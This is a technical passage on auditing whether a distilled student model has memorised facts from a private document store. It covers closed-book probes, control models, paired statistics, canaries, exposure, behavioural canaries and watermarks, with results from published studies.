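Suppose the student has absorbed 5% of the facts. On 400 free-answer questions, it could get about 20 right, while a control might get almost none. If each question instead offered four options, the student would get about 115 right, compared with 100 for pure guessing. Luck alone can easily move a count of that size by 17 in either direction, so a multiple-choice test could miss a leak that free answers would reveal.

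If all the clinic's extensions begin with 44 and the wrong options do not, a student can pick 4417 just because it has learned the pattern. Other real extensions from the same store make better wrong options.

Instructions about format can change a model's score more than a leak does. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified Qwen model with four billion weights the questions from ROPES, a reading-comprehension test, without the passages. The model scored 1.8 out of 100 when it received only the question, and 35.6 with the same weights when it was also told to output nothing but the answer. The score was F1, which measures word overlap and penalises extra words, so a correct answer inside a long reply scored very low. The clinic should therefore give the student and the control identical prompts, and accept a reply of any length that gives 4417 as the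 answer, unless it lists several numbers.

### Scoring by probability

A written reply shows only one of the answers the student might give. A tester who can read the token probabilities can also measure how much more likely the right answer is than wrong answers that look equally plausible:

$$m(q) = \log p(a \mid q) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(d_k \mid q)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the right answer, and $d_1$ to $d_K$ are plausible wrong answers (distractors). In the earlier case, the control gives 4417 a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the student gives it 1 in 100. If both models give every distractor 1 in 10,000, the control's margin $m$ is zero and the student's is 4.6. A single free-answer question would almost certainly miss what the student has learned.

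The clinic should subtract the control's margin from the student's, because some numbers are more common than others in ordinary text. It should also choose distractors with the same number of tokens as the right answer, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. With 99 distractors, the right answer has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first by luck, so guessing is much less of a problem than in ordinary multiple choice.

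A positive margin relative to the control is evidence that the fact has left a trace in the weights, but a user may still be unable to extract it. A margin of zero does not prove that the fact is absent, because a model can store a fact and fail to recall it when asked in a particular way.

### Models trained to look facts up

In the closest published experiment to the clinic's test, researchers tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. For *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. An annotating model first marked facts in the text as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769, which gave a database of 54.6 million facts. The researchers then inserted a database lookup and its result before each marked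 fact, and masked the result from the loss.

The mask did not remove the date from the training targets altogether, because the sentence's own copy, which follows the lookup, stayed in the loss. As with the copied evidence in R-Search, the model could copy this text from its input, so training put little pressure on it to memorize the date.

Zhao and colleagues trained models of four sizes this way, plus a standard model of each size on the same text without lookups. They then tested the lookup models with the database on and off, using two measures. For FactScore, a model writes short biographies of 100 people, which are split into single claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that a reference source supports. T-REx consists of 11,615 statements with the last word missing, and an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five words the model writes.

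| Weights | FactScore, standard | FactScore, database off | FactScore, database on | T-REx, standard | T-REx, database off | T-REx, database on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 10.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 41.2% | 32.0% | 54.6% |
| 176M | 10.1 | 11.3 | 30.6 | 46.3% | 34.9% | 54.1% |
| 355M | 14.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.9% | 36.4% | 58.7% |
| 382M | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 52.0% | 38.5% | 58.1% |

With the database off, every lookup model fell well below its standard counterpart on T-REx. On FactScore, the largest model lost only 1.2 points, and the two smallest scored higher than standard models trained on every fact unmasked.

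The measures probably disagree because T-REx tests a fixed set of facts, so a model that lacks one has to guess, while FactScore checks whatever claims the model makes. A biography that stays with "he is a Japanese footballer" can therefore score higher than one full of invented dates, although a reader learns less from it. The standard models' scores are also so low that there is little room to fall below them, and a gap of 1.2 points over 100 biographies may well be noise. T-REx is better for a leakage test, but many of its answers are easy to guess. For example, the correct completion of "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" is "actor".

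The 38.5% is hard to interpret because it includes correct guesses. Zhao and colleagues took the drop from 58.1% as evidence that their models retrieve facts instead of memorising them, though they acknowledged that some knowledge remains in the weights. The drop shows how much the model relies on its database. Measuring how much it stored would also require the score of a similar model that had never been trained on the facts, and they did not train one. If such a model scored 38%, the lookup model stored almost nothing. If it scored 20%, ordinary training added 32 points and the lookup model kept 18.5 of them, or 58%. Training a model on a version of Wikipedia with the values shuffled among similar entities would have provided this baseline, much as the clinic's decoy store does.

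Weak evidence suggests that the missing figure is below 38.5%. OpenAI's GPT-2 with 355 million weights scored 28.4% on T-REx, while the lookup model of the same design and size scored 36.4% with its database off. GPT-2 is not a clean baseline, because it had trained on general web text, which repeats some of the same facts. The lookup model had also trained far more on predicting how Wikipedia sentences end. The eight-point difference could therefore reflect stored facts, familiar phrasing or both.

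Zhao and colleagues also tracked the loss on the masked values in a separate fine-tuning experiment. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whose details could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The loss on the values fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high throughout training with masking. This is good evidence that masking prevents direct memorisation, but it comes from a different training run from the one that produced the 38.5%. The researchers also measured the loss at the position where the database normally inserts its result. Some of the high loss may arise because a model trained with masking is not trained to predict text there. Measuring the loss on the same values in plain sentences, with no lookup before them, would show whether it does.

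The TOFU benchmark compares a model that has supposedly forgotten 5% of the authors in its dataset with one that never trained on them. Zhao and colleagues deleted those authors from the database and found no statistically significant difference between the two models. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers about ten authors and 200 questions, so it can easily miss a small leak.

### The 2026 successor

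*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from an overlapping team and uses more tests. The team replaced the fixed triples with free-form spans of text and had the model search with its internal state instead of a written query. To switch the database off, they blocked the special tokens that start a lookup, so the model had to continue in plain text. The clinic could block its student's search command in the same way. Returning an empty results page would be worse, because it would test how the student reacts to a failed search.

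These are the results for their model with 360 million weights, trained on Wikipedia:

| Test | Standard model | Database off | Database on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general quiz questions) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 |
| PopQA (questions on rarely read-about subjects) | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard questions with short answers) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 |

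The two older measures diverge more here. With its database off, the lookup model scored 19 points below the standard model on T-REx but almost nine points above it on FactScore. Masking facts is unlikely to have made the model store more of them. More likely, the model learned to write biographies with fewer or safer claims. Nobody can check this, because Feldman and colleagues do not report the number of claims per biography with the database off.

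The SimpleQA result can't be used to judge leakage, because the standard model answered only three of 1,000 questions even though it was trained on Wikipedia without masking. A low score from the lookup model therefore doesn't show that masking worked. A probe set is useful only if a model that absorbed the facts scores well on it. The clinic can check this with a positive control, by training a student model on some of its protocols and confirming that it passes.

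Feldman and colleagues conclude that their method moves factual knowledge out of the weights. The T-REx gap supports a weaker claim, that the lookup model stored less of this knowledge than the standard model. The researchers also repeated the TOFU comparison and again found no significant difference, but the other five tests still lack a comparison model that was never trained on the facts.

Their check of 25 annotated Wikipedia articles found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, which would have escaped the mask and stayed in the loss as ordinary text. If that rate is typical, millions of facts went unmasked in a corpus with about 240 million marked spans. About 16 of the 790 model-written training questions also gave facts away. One asked which position a scientist held before becoming a reader, which reveals that he became a reader. The clinic's probes need the same check,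 because a question that contains its own answer raises every model's score.

### How much deliberate distillation puts into the weights

Training a student model to absorb new material can greatly raise its closed-book accuracy. Talaei and colleagues raised accuracy on undergraduate chemistry questions from 49.9% to 66.3% in a model with four billion weights, and from 45.2% to 75.5% in one with 14 billion. After the correction for guessing among four options, the share of questions the models could answer rose from about 33% to 55% in the smaller model and from about 27% to 67% in the larger one.

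These gains do not measure leakage from documents, because the teacher had none. It saw only each training question and its correct answer. The students trained on 2,674 such questions and were tested on 507 new ones, so they had to apply what they had learned to different problems. Some of the improvement also comes from how they answer. When Talaei and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, the untrained smaller model scored 12.8%, because many of its replies were cut off before reaching an answer. The 49.9% figure comes from raising the limit to 16,384 tokens. Training shortened the average reply from 2,864 tokens to 508. A tester who compared 12.8% with 66.3% would therefore report a gain of more than 53 points, most of it caused by the length limit. A control student whose teacher saw the answer to a different question would help separate gains in chemistry from changes in answering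 style, as a similar control did in the mathematics experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues.

The other two tasks in the same study, on the fictional company's memo and a Wikipedia article about Cyclone Ditwah, are more like the clinic's. Each has about 1,130 training questions and 100 test questions. On the cyclone article, the base model scored below 20%, and the student trained on teacher-written answers scored 78%. Talaei and colleagues conclude from "below 20%" that the base model lacked the article's content, which is reasonable when the gain is about 60 points. The clinic may be looking for a gain of five or six points, so it would need the exact baseline.

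Context distillation from whole documents gives a more relevant benchmark. Cho and colleagues' students closed a little over half of the gap to a model with the document in its prompt. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result on some tests with a quicker method, a network that turns each passage into a LoRA adapter, as in Doc-to-LoRA. These are the F1 scores when the prompt asked for the answer alone:

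| Test | No passage | Adapter, no passage in the prompt | Passage in the prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers stated in one passage) | 15.1 | 46.3 | 71.1 | 56% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 35.6 | 49.4 | 57.1 | 64% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | 7.6 | 14.3 | 37.1 | 23% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 20.7 | 28.7 | 65.2 | 18% |

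The adapter carried over facts stated in one place much better than answers that require combining several facts. This suggests that the clinic's single values, such as extension numbers and dose limits, are the most likely to leak, and that probes requiring several protocols at once would understate a leak. Zhong et al. and Cho et al. both handled each document separately, so the clinic's student model will probably retain less.

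### Invented and altered facts

On ROPES, the model scored 35.6 with no passage and 49.4 with the adapter, so most of the final score could have come from prior knowledge. Zhong and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks cannot separate prior knowledge from information in the passage, and they designed three probes that can be answered correctly only from the passage, along with two checks for side effects. All five can be adapted for a restricted corpus.

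| Probe | What it measures | A version for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a passage that differ in one made-up value | Whether each adapter gives the value from its own copy | One student learns from the real store, with 4417, and another from the decoy store, with 4982 |
| A passage about fictional people or things | Recall of facts that no earlier training could have supplied | A protocol for a device that does not exist |
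| A passage that contradicts a well-known fact | Whether the answer follows the passage or prior knowledge | A protocol that departs from national guidance |
| A question paired with the adapter for an unrelated passage | How often the model is right without the relevant content | A student trained on another clinic's protocols |
| General questions unrelated to the passage | Damage to the model's other abilities | Medical exam questions that no protocol covers |

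The paired design is the most useful of these for the clinic because it needs no search of public text. The clinic asks both students the same question about the fridge. If one outputs 4417 and the other 4982, each has almost certainly learned the number from its own store. If both output 4417, the number is probably on a public website or in the base model. If neither outputs its own number, the clinic has found no leak for that fact. The clinic already needs the decoy student as a control, so the only extra work is marking a second set of answers. It should delete the decoy student afterwards, because that student will have learned the wrong dose limits.

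The check on general questions guards against a false negative. If distillation has damaged the student's ability to follow instructions, the student may fail probes on facts it has absorbed, and its low closed-book score would wrongly suggest that the content hadn't leaked.

Fictional protocols show whether a training method can store new facts, but their results call for some caution because an odd invented device may be easier or harder to remember than the fortieth dose limit in a list. Researchers can also plant invented facts in the real store to test whether anyone used the documents.

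### Search agents that answer without searching

*Glasseek* describes the problem of search agents answering from memory. The clinic can check for this in ordinary logs, with the search tool left on, by counting how many trajectories without a search still end with a correct corpus fact. Each such answer came from the weights, the conversation or a guess, and the control's rate roughly indicates how often guesses are correct.

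The check takes almost no effort and reflects how staff use the assistant, but it gives only a partial count of what the student has memorised. The student chooses when to skip a search, so its unsearched answers are a biased sample, probably tilted towards easy questions. A student that always searches would pass even if it had memorised every protocol. The clinic should treat correct unsearched answers as a reason to investigate and use the closed-book probes to estimate how much has leaked.

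### Comparing the student with the control

Suppose the clinic asks its 400 free-answer questions and the student gets 52 right, or 13%. The control gets 28 right, or 7%, mostly on yes-or-no rules and common dose limits. The gap is six percentage points. If the clinic treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{400} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

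and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 2 to 10 points.

The scores are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for any model, and those tell the clinic nothing about leakage. A paired analysis sets them aside and looks only at the questions on which the models differ. Suppose both models got the same 20 questions right. The student then got 32 right that the control missed, and the control got 8 right that the student missed. With $b = 32$, $c = 8$ and $n = 400$, the standard error is

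$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.016$$

The gap is still six points, but the interval narrows to about 3 to 9. If the protocols had made no difference, each of the 40 disagreements would have been equally likely to favour either model, and a split of 32 to 8 or more extreme would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. Pairing narrows the interval more when the two models tend to get the same questions right, and would not narrow it if their correct answers overlapped only by chance.

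If the 400 facts are a random sample of the 10,000, a gap of six points means the student can produce roughly 600 facts that the control cannot (range about 300 to 900). If the clinic removed public facts first, the estimate applies only to facts that would pass the same filter.

The calculation assumes 400 separate pieces of evidence. If the clinic asks about each fact in four forms, it should combine the results into one per fact, because the 1,600 answers still cover only 400 facts. Questions from the same protocol also tend to succeed or fail together, since a protocol that came up often in training exposes the model to all its facts. The usual way to account for this is to resample whole protocols many times, recalculate the gap each time and take the interval from the spread of results.

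None of this accounts for randomness in training. A second control, trained with a different random seed, might answer 20 questions correctly or 36. Training two or three controls is expensive, but the clinic could then judge whether six points is more than the ordinary difference between two students that never learned from the real protocols.

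## Marked text planted in the documents

The clinic needs a control student to interpret a closed-book answer of 4417, because nobody drew that number at random. It doesn't need one for a canary, which is invented text with one part drawn at random. The clinic plants the canary in the store before the teacher reads it.

Suppose the clinic adds a protocol for a nonexistent device, the Velmoor blood warmer, and gives it a randomly drawn three-digit reset code, 583. The other 999 possible codes serve as the comparison. After training, the clinic gives the student the words "The reset code for the Velmoor blood warmer is" and ranks all the codes from 000 to 999 by the probability the student assigns them. The student may well assign higher probabilities to some codes, such as 999 or 123, regardless of any leak. But because the clinic drew 583 at random, that code is equally likely to have any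 rank if nothing has leaked, so the clinic can interpret the result without a second student.

### Exposure and rank

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this ranking into a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of candidates, and a rank of 1 means that the model assigns the planted one the highest probability. If 583 ranks first among 1,000, the exposure is about 10 bits, and chance alone would produce that result once in 1,000 tries ($p = 0.001$). If it ranks third, the exposure is about 8.4 bits and $p$ is 0.003. A code in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1 bit, the median for a model that has learned nothing. Exposure is the p-value on a logarithmic scale, so each extra bit halves the probability of ranking that high by chance.

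A model may not write a planted code even when the code ranks high. Carlini and colleagues trained a small network on financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017", then scored all one billion alternatives. The planted number ranked first, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so a tester who only read its output would have missed the leak.

One canary gives one p-value. The clinic would do better with 20, each with its own invented device and randomly drawn code. If nothing has leaked, about two of the 20 codes should land in the top tenth of their rankings, and the chance of seven or more doing so is about 0.2%. Pooling the results can reveal a weak leak even if no code ranks first. It is also fairer than reporting only the best of the 20, because there is a 2% chance that at least one code ranks first by luck.

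The random draw also limits false alarms. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024), a tester who flags a model only when the planted string ranks in the top 1% of all possible strings will raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) offers a similar guarantee to copyright holders who mark several documents before publishing them. The clinic loses the guarantee if it picks a memorable code, redraws because 111 looks odd, or lets one of the unused codes into another document about the same device.

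### From the store to the student

In most canary experiments, researchers put the marked text straight into the training data. The clinic can't do that without changing what it is testing, because its student never trains on the protocols. A planted code has to pass through four stages:

1. The search tool has to retrieve the protocol. Staff do not ask about a device that does not exist, so the clinic must add questions about it.
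2. The teacher has to use the code, either in its written answer or in the probabilities it gives to the student.
3. The answer has to survive cleaning. A filter may remove it as a duplicate or as meaningless text.
4. The student has to learn the code from whatever remains.

Suppose the clinic writes 25 questions about the blood warmer, the average number for a protocol, and leaves the code 583 out of all of them. The search tool finds the protocol for 20 questions. The teacher mentions the code in only six answers, because most of the questions don't concern it, and a filter removes two of those. The student therefore trains on four copies of the code. If 583 ranks 400th, these counts help to explain why. If the student had trained on no copies, the low rank would show that the code never reached the training data, not how readily the student learns codes.

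In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes no answers, so there are none to count. The clinic can instead log the probabilities that the teacher and the student each give to 583 whenever the student starts to state a code. A string of random characters may give a misleadingly reassuring result here, because it consists of tokens that the student finds very improbable, and training with reverse KL hardly teaches the student such tokens. This is less of a problem with a three-digit code, because the student already gives every digit some probability.

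### Codes the student can see and codes it cannot

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied the last stage in detail. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. They added 64 canaries, each an ordinary question with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference that the model had to write in its answer. They trained one version of the model with the reference also in the input and another with it blanked out, then tested both with the reference hidden.

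Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the reference had been visible in the input, but reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances when the reference had been missing. The model trained with visible references had learned to copy from the input. When given a different reference, it wrote that one every time. A model that reads screenshots behaved similarly. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances of visible codes, but reached the maximum after four appearances of blanked-out codes. That test had about nine trillion possible codes, so the researchers ranked each planted code against a random sample of 19,999 others.

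These results support the earlier inference that copied evidence leaks mainly into a student trained without the documents. The clinic's student is trained that way, since its input contains a question and 583 appears only in the target answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, so the result applies more directly to the clinic's written answers than to on-policy distillation.

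They also tried inputs that gave the code in an obscured form, such as binary, and exposure mostly fell between the two extremes. A student therefore seems less likely to store a fact that it can work out from the question, which is another reason to plant arbitrary values.

### Rare text in synthetic data

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a canary carries over when a teacher model fine-tuned on private text writes synthetic text for release. They used Mistral-7B and two datasets, about 43,000 film review excerpts and 120,000 news articles. For each target model, they prepared 1,000 canaries and added about half of them to the training data, 12 times each. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

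The researchers tried to tell the included canaries from the others in two ways. With access to the model, they used the probability it gave to each canary. With only the synthetic text, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens and calculated how probable each canary was according to those counts. Both methods compared the result with four reference models, each trained on a different half of the canaries. These are the AUROC figures:

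| Canary | Film reviews, from the model | Film reviews, from the synthetic text | News, from the model | News, from the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the same source | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Generated text with rare wording | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The model had learned the rare canaries almost perfectly, but their wording was unlikely to appear in the film reviews it wrote. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries rarer still, detection from the model kept improving, while detection from the synthetic text fell towards chance. Rare canaries had to appear 8 to 16 times as often for detection from the synthetic text to match detection from the model.

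A search for the canaries' own words would have found almost nothing. The researchers looked in the synthetic film reviews for eight-word sequences from a 50-word canary and found about 0.1 on average, whether or not the model had trained on that canary. The evidence of training was a slight change in how often word pairs appeared, which no one reading the text would notice.

This led them to canaries with an ordinary opening and a rare ending. The opening makes the model more likely to start a sentence the same way, and the ending gives it something distinctive to memorise. With 16 copies of each canary, the best mixed design reached an AUROC of 0.760 on film reviews, compared with 0.673 for canaries that were rare throughout and 0.741 for wholly ordinary ones. On news, it reached 0.716, compared with 0.692 for the rare canaries and 0.676 for the ordinary ones.

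The improvement disappears at a strict false-positive rate of 1%, where the same mixed canaries were detected 6.9% of the time on both datasets. Wholly ordinary canaries were detected more often on film reviews (10.1%), as were wholly rare ones on news (8.9%). A clinic that can tolerate few false alarms has no clear reason to prefer the mixed design.

The clinic's teacher also differs from the model that Meeus and colleagues studied, which held the canaries in its weights and wrote from a general prompt, so a canary could only influence the text indirectly. The clinic's teacher has the protocol in its prompt and answers a question about it, so a code that the question asks for should pass into the answer directly, however rare it is. The study's findings probably apply better to details that no question asks for, such as an unusual phrase in a protocol's introduction.

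### Training a second model on the synthetic text

Counting word pairs may miss effects that are spread thinly over a whole dataset. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to collect them. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, on emails from the energy company Enron, and added 3,000 canaries to the training data while keeping 3,000 similar ones out. The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 new emails. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Gemma on these emails, then tested the copy for the original canaries. Each canary's score was

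$$s(c) = \log p_{\text{trained copy}}(c) - \log p_{\text{untrained Gemma}}(c)$$

The second term corrects for canaries that any model would consider likely.

Most of the canaries came from asking Gemma for a realistic company email at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. At a temperature of 0.8 the result reads like an ordinary email, and at 2 it starts sensibly but breaks down into fragments. The table gives the share of canaries caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, so random guessing would catch 1%.

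| Canary | Word pairs, 10 copies | Trained copy, 10 copies | Trained copy, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated email, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Generated email, temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary opening, rarer ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Real emails kept out of the dataset | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested |

With ten copies of each canary, the trained-copy method is far more sensitive than the word-pair method. However, Mitchell and colleagues ran the word-pair method without reference models, which makes it weaker than the version Meeus and colleagues used. With three copies, neither method detects much. Ten copies of 3,000 canaries also made up 6.4% of the training data, more than most owners of a real corpus would accept.

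The paper's text says the copy was trained only on synthetic emails, but the pseudocode also passes the planted canaries to that step. If the copy had trained on the canaries, the result would not be evidence about the synthetic emails. The pseudocode is probably mistaken, because the researchers found the canaries much harder to detect in the copy than in the original fine-tuned model, and direct training should have closed most of that gap.

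The clinic's student is already trained on the teacher's text, so testing it for canaries amounts to the same audit. The separate copy is useful earlier, before the clinic hands its 50,000 answers to a contractor. The clinic can train an inexpensive model on those answers and check whether it reproduces the invented reset codes.

How the student is trained affects which canaries work. In a smaller Gemma model, full fine-tuning on ten copies made random tokens perfectly identifiable, but LoRA adapters with less capacity learned natural-looking emails better than random tokens, which they learned poorly. A clinic that trains its student through a small adapter could therefore find no trace of the random strings it planted, even though the student has learned dose limits written in plain English.

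### Canaries in behaviour

A model can also train on documents without learning to repeat any of them. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), written at Google, presents a test for customers who suspect that a provider is using their documents in reinforcement learning. The test assumes that the provider logs each document, question, answer and user rating. The terms of service allow the provider to train on the question, answer and rating, but not on the document.

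The customer marks some of its own conversations in three places. It puts a trigger, a short label with random letters and digits, near the start of the document. In the question, it tells the model to insert a certain pattern if the trigger is present. The pattern might be a few emoji, a run of punctuation or a meaningless signature in capital letters. The customer then rates answers slightly more favourably when the trigger and the pattern appear together. The provider uses the ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

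To look for an effect, the customer takes new documents and makes two versions of each, with and without a trigger. The test compares how likely the assistant considers the pattern in each case:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(m \mid d_i^{*}, q_i, a_i) - \log p(m \mid d_i, q_i, a_i)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the pattern, $d_i$ a document, $d_i^{*}$ the same document with the trigger, $q_i$ the question, and $a_i$ the start of the answer, up to where the pattern would go. Comparing each document with and without the trigger cancels out differences between documents in how likely they are to prompt odd punctuation. The customer needs an assistant that returns token probabilities, which only some commercial services provide.

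Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, answering questions about documents and summarising meetings. For each task, they trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without, and marked 1% of the training examples. Both groups received the marked questions and answers, so a high score required a link between the pattern and the document.

| Test | AUROC (5–95% interval) | Violating models caught at 10% false alarms (5–95% interval) |
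|---|---|---|
| Behavioural canary, document questions | 0.756 (0.665–0.842) | 67% (33–77%) |
| Behavioural canary, meeting summaries | 0.762 (0.682–0.844) | 60% (43–71%) |
| Random string in the document, document questions | 0.537 (0.412–0.658) | 10% (3–37%) |

The intervals are wide because each row is based on few models. The threshold for a 10% false-positive rate depends on the five highest scores among 50 models, and the random-string test used only 30 models in each group. Chen and colleagues also report that detection on the document questions stays level as the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1%. With 50 clean models, a single false positive is a rate of 2%, so the experiment can't establish how the test performs at 1%.

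Chen and colleagues estimate that only 17% to 23% of the signal passed from the reward model to the assistant, and suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model accounts for the loss. On document questions, the trigger raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48, but raised the pattern's log-probability in the trained assistant by only about 0.08, which makes the pattern roughly 8% more likely. For meeting summaries, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. The effect was weaker with 0.5% of the data marked and close to zero with 0.1%.

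In a training set of 30,000 to 140,000 conversations, 1% means that roughly 300 to 1,400 marked conversations survive the provider's filtering. A large customer could produce that many, but a single clinic might struggle to. The models had only about two billion weights or fewer, and Chen and colleagues describe the work as a controlled feasibility study. They did not test the effect of a provider filtering the conversations or mixing them into a much larger and more varied dataset.

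The random string failed in these experiments because it was in the document, which the model received as input, and no answer had to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models learn very little about codes in the input even when the answer does repeat them. So the 0.54 is a poor guide to the clinic's case, where the student must produce the reset code without seeing the protocol.

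A positive behavioural test shows that the provider used documents in training, but not that the assistant stored any of their contents. A clinic that uploads its protocols to a vendor's assistant may still want to know about the breach of contract, but it would need closed-book probes or text canaries to find out whether the assistant can now give out details from them, such as extension 4417.

### Invented facts and corpus-wide watermarks

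The blood warmer's reset code is an invented fact. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) develops the same idea for owners of copyrighted text and describes how to produce many such facts. The owner picks a category such as food or clothing, has a language model list plausible values for each attribute, chooses one value for each at random, and has a second model write documents about the result. One example is "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". The countries not chosen serve as the comparison, as the unused reset codes do for the clinic. The documents read normally, so filters are less likely to remove them, and the owner can test for the fact with an ordinary question.

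Random strings are easier to make and more fragile. Wei and colleagues tested random character sequences and also tried replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. More training data weakened these marks, though using a larger model could offset this. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, they could also reliably detect hashes, long random-looking codes that already occur on the web, if a hash had occurred at least 90 times in the training data. The substituted letters would probably be lost at the first step of the clinic's pipeline, because the teacher writes its own answer rather than copying the text.

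A watermark can instead cover the whole corpus. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, and reports higher AUROC than earlier watermarks for models trained directly on the altered text. Swapping in synonyms is risky in a medical protocol, where "withhold" and "withdraw" are different instructions. The other common approach, which Jovanović and colleagues used on retrieval stores, is to rephrase documents to favour a secret set of words.

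The clinic tests for that kind of mark by counting favoured words in the student's answers. If the secret set contains half the vocabulary, about 50% of the words in unmarked text should be favoured. Suppose the student writes 10,000 words with the search tool off and 5,200 are in the set. If the words were independent, the standard error would be 50 words, so the excess of 200 would be four standard errors, which chance would produce about three times in 100,000. But words are not independent, and the student may happen to use words in the set more often than others. The clinic can handle both problems by drawing 999 other secret sets, counting how many of the student's words fall in each, and checking where the real set's count ranks.

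*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that text from a watermarked model leaves detectable traces in another model fine-tuned on it, whereas unmarked text is hard to detect in the most realistic conditions. If the clinic watermarked its teacher's answers, this result would apply directly, but detecting the mark would only confirm that the student learned from the teacher, which the clinic already knows. To detect leakage from the protocols, the mark has to be in the protocols and survive the teacher's rewording. Jovanović and colleagues showed that words favoured by a watermark can carry over from documents into a system's replies. Each experiment covers only one of the two steps, rewording and training, and the mark may be too weak to detect after both.

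None of these papers compares all four designs in one pipeline, so the table is a judgement based on their results and how each mark works.

| Design | When the teacher answers in its own words | When the clinic cleans the answers | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Lost unless a question asks for it | Filters may remove it as meaningless text | The student stored that string |
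| Invented fact | Survives if a question asks for it | Usually survives, because it reads normally | The student stored a fact from the store |
| Behavioural pattern | Survives only if the teacher follows it and training rewards it | An odd signature may be removed | Marked documents influenced training |
| Corpus-wide watermark | Weakened by every change of wording | Survives, because no single answer stands out | The student learned from text based on the corpus, with no indication of which facts |

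Invented facts best fit the clinic's main worry, which is that the model can reveal staff facts with the search tool off. A corpus-wide watermark is a useful addition because it covers every protocol, including those without a canary.

### Whether a mark is learned like real content

The main objection to canaries is that a planted mark may be easier or harder to learn than the dose limits and phone numbers the clinic cares about. The experiments above found both. Models memorised rare text more strongly than ordinary text but passed it on less in their writing, and small adapters hardly learned random tokens. Carlini and colleagues recommended highly unusual canaries to approximate the worst case and ordinary-looking ones to get closer to the average. A clinic that plants only one kind will not know which of the two it has measured.

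Whether a model memorises a canary depends on more than the number of copies in its training data. Carlini and colleagues found that four copies were enough for a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to memorise a canary completely. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, 10,000 copies among a billion sequences raised exposure only to about 10, far too low to extract the canary.

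A canary's exposure also depends on when the model sees it during training. In the bank experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model each blanked-out reference eight times, either early, midway or late in training. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update, median exposure rose from 3.68 for early canaries to 13.29 for late ones. When the learning rate fell gradually towards zero, as it does in many training runs, the order reversed, and late canaries had a median of 1.32. A clinic that adds its canaries as a final batch could get a reading that is much too high or much too low, depending on the learning-rate schedule.

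Canaries affect one another's exposure. References that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29, the maximum, when others appeared more often. The mixed runs also contained a different total number of canary examples, so repetition of the shared format may partly explain the difference. Planting some canaries dozens of times to ensure a signal can make the rare ones look more memorable than they would alone.

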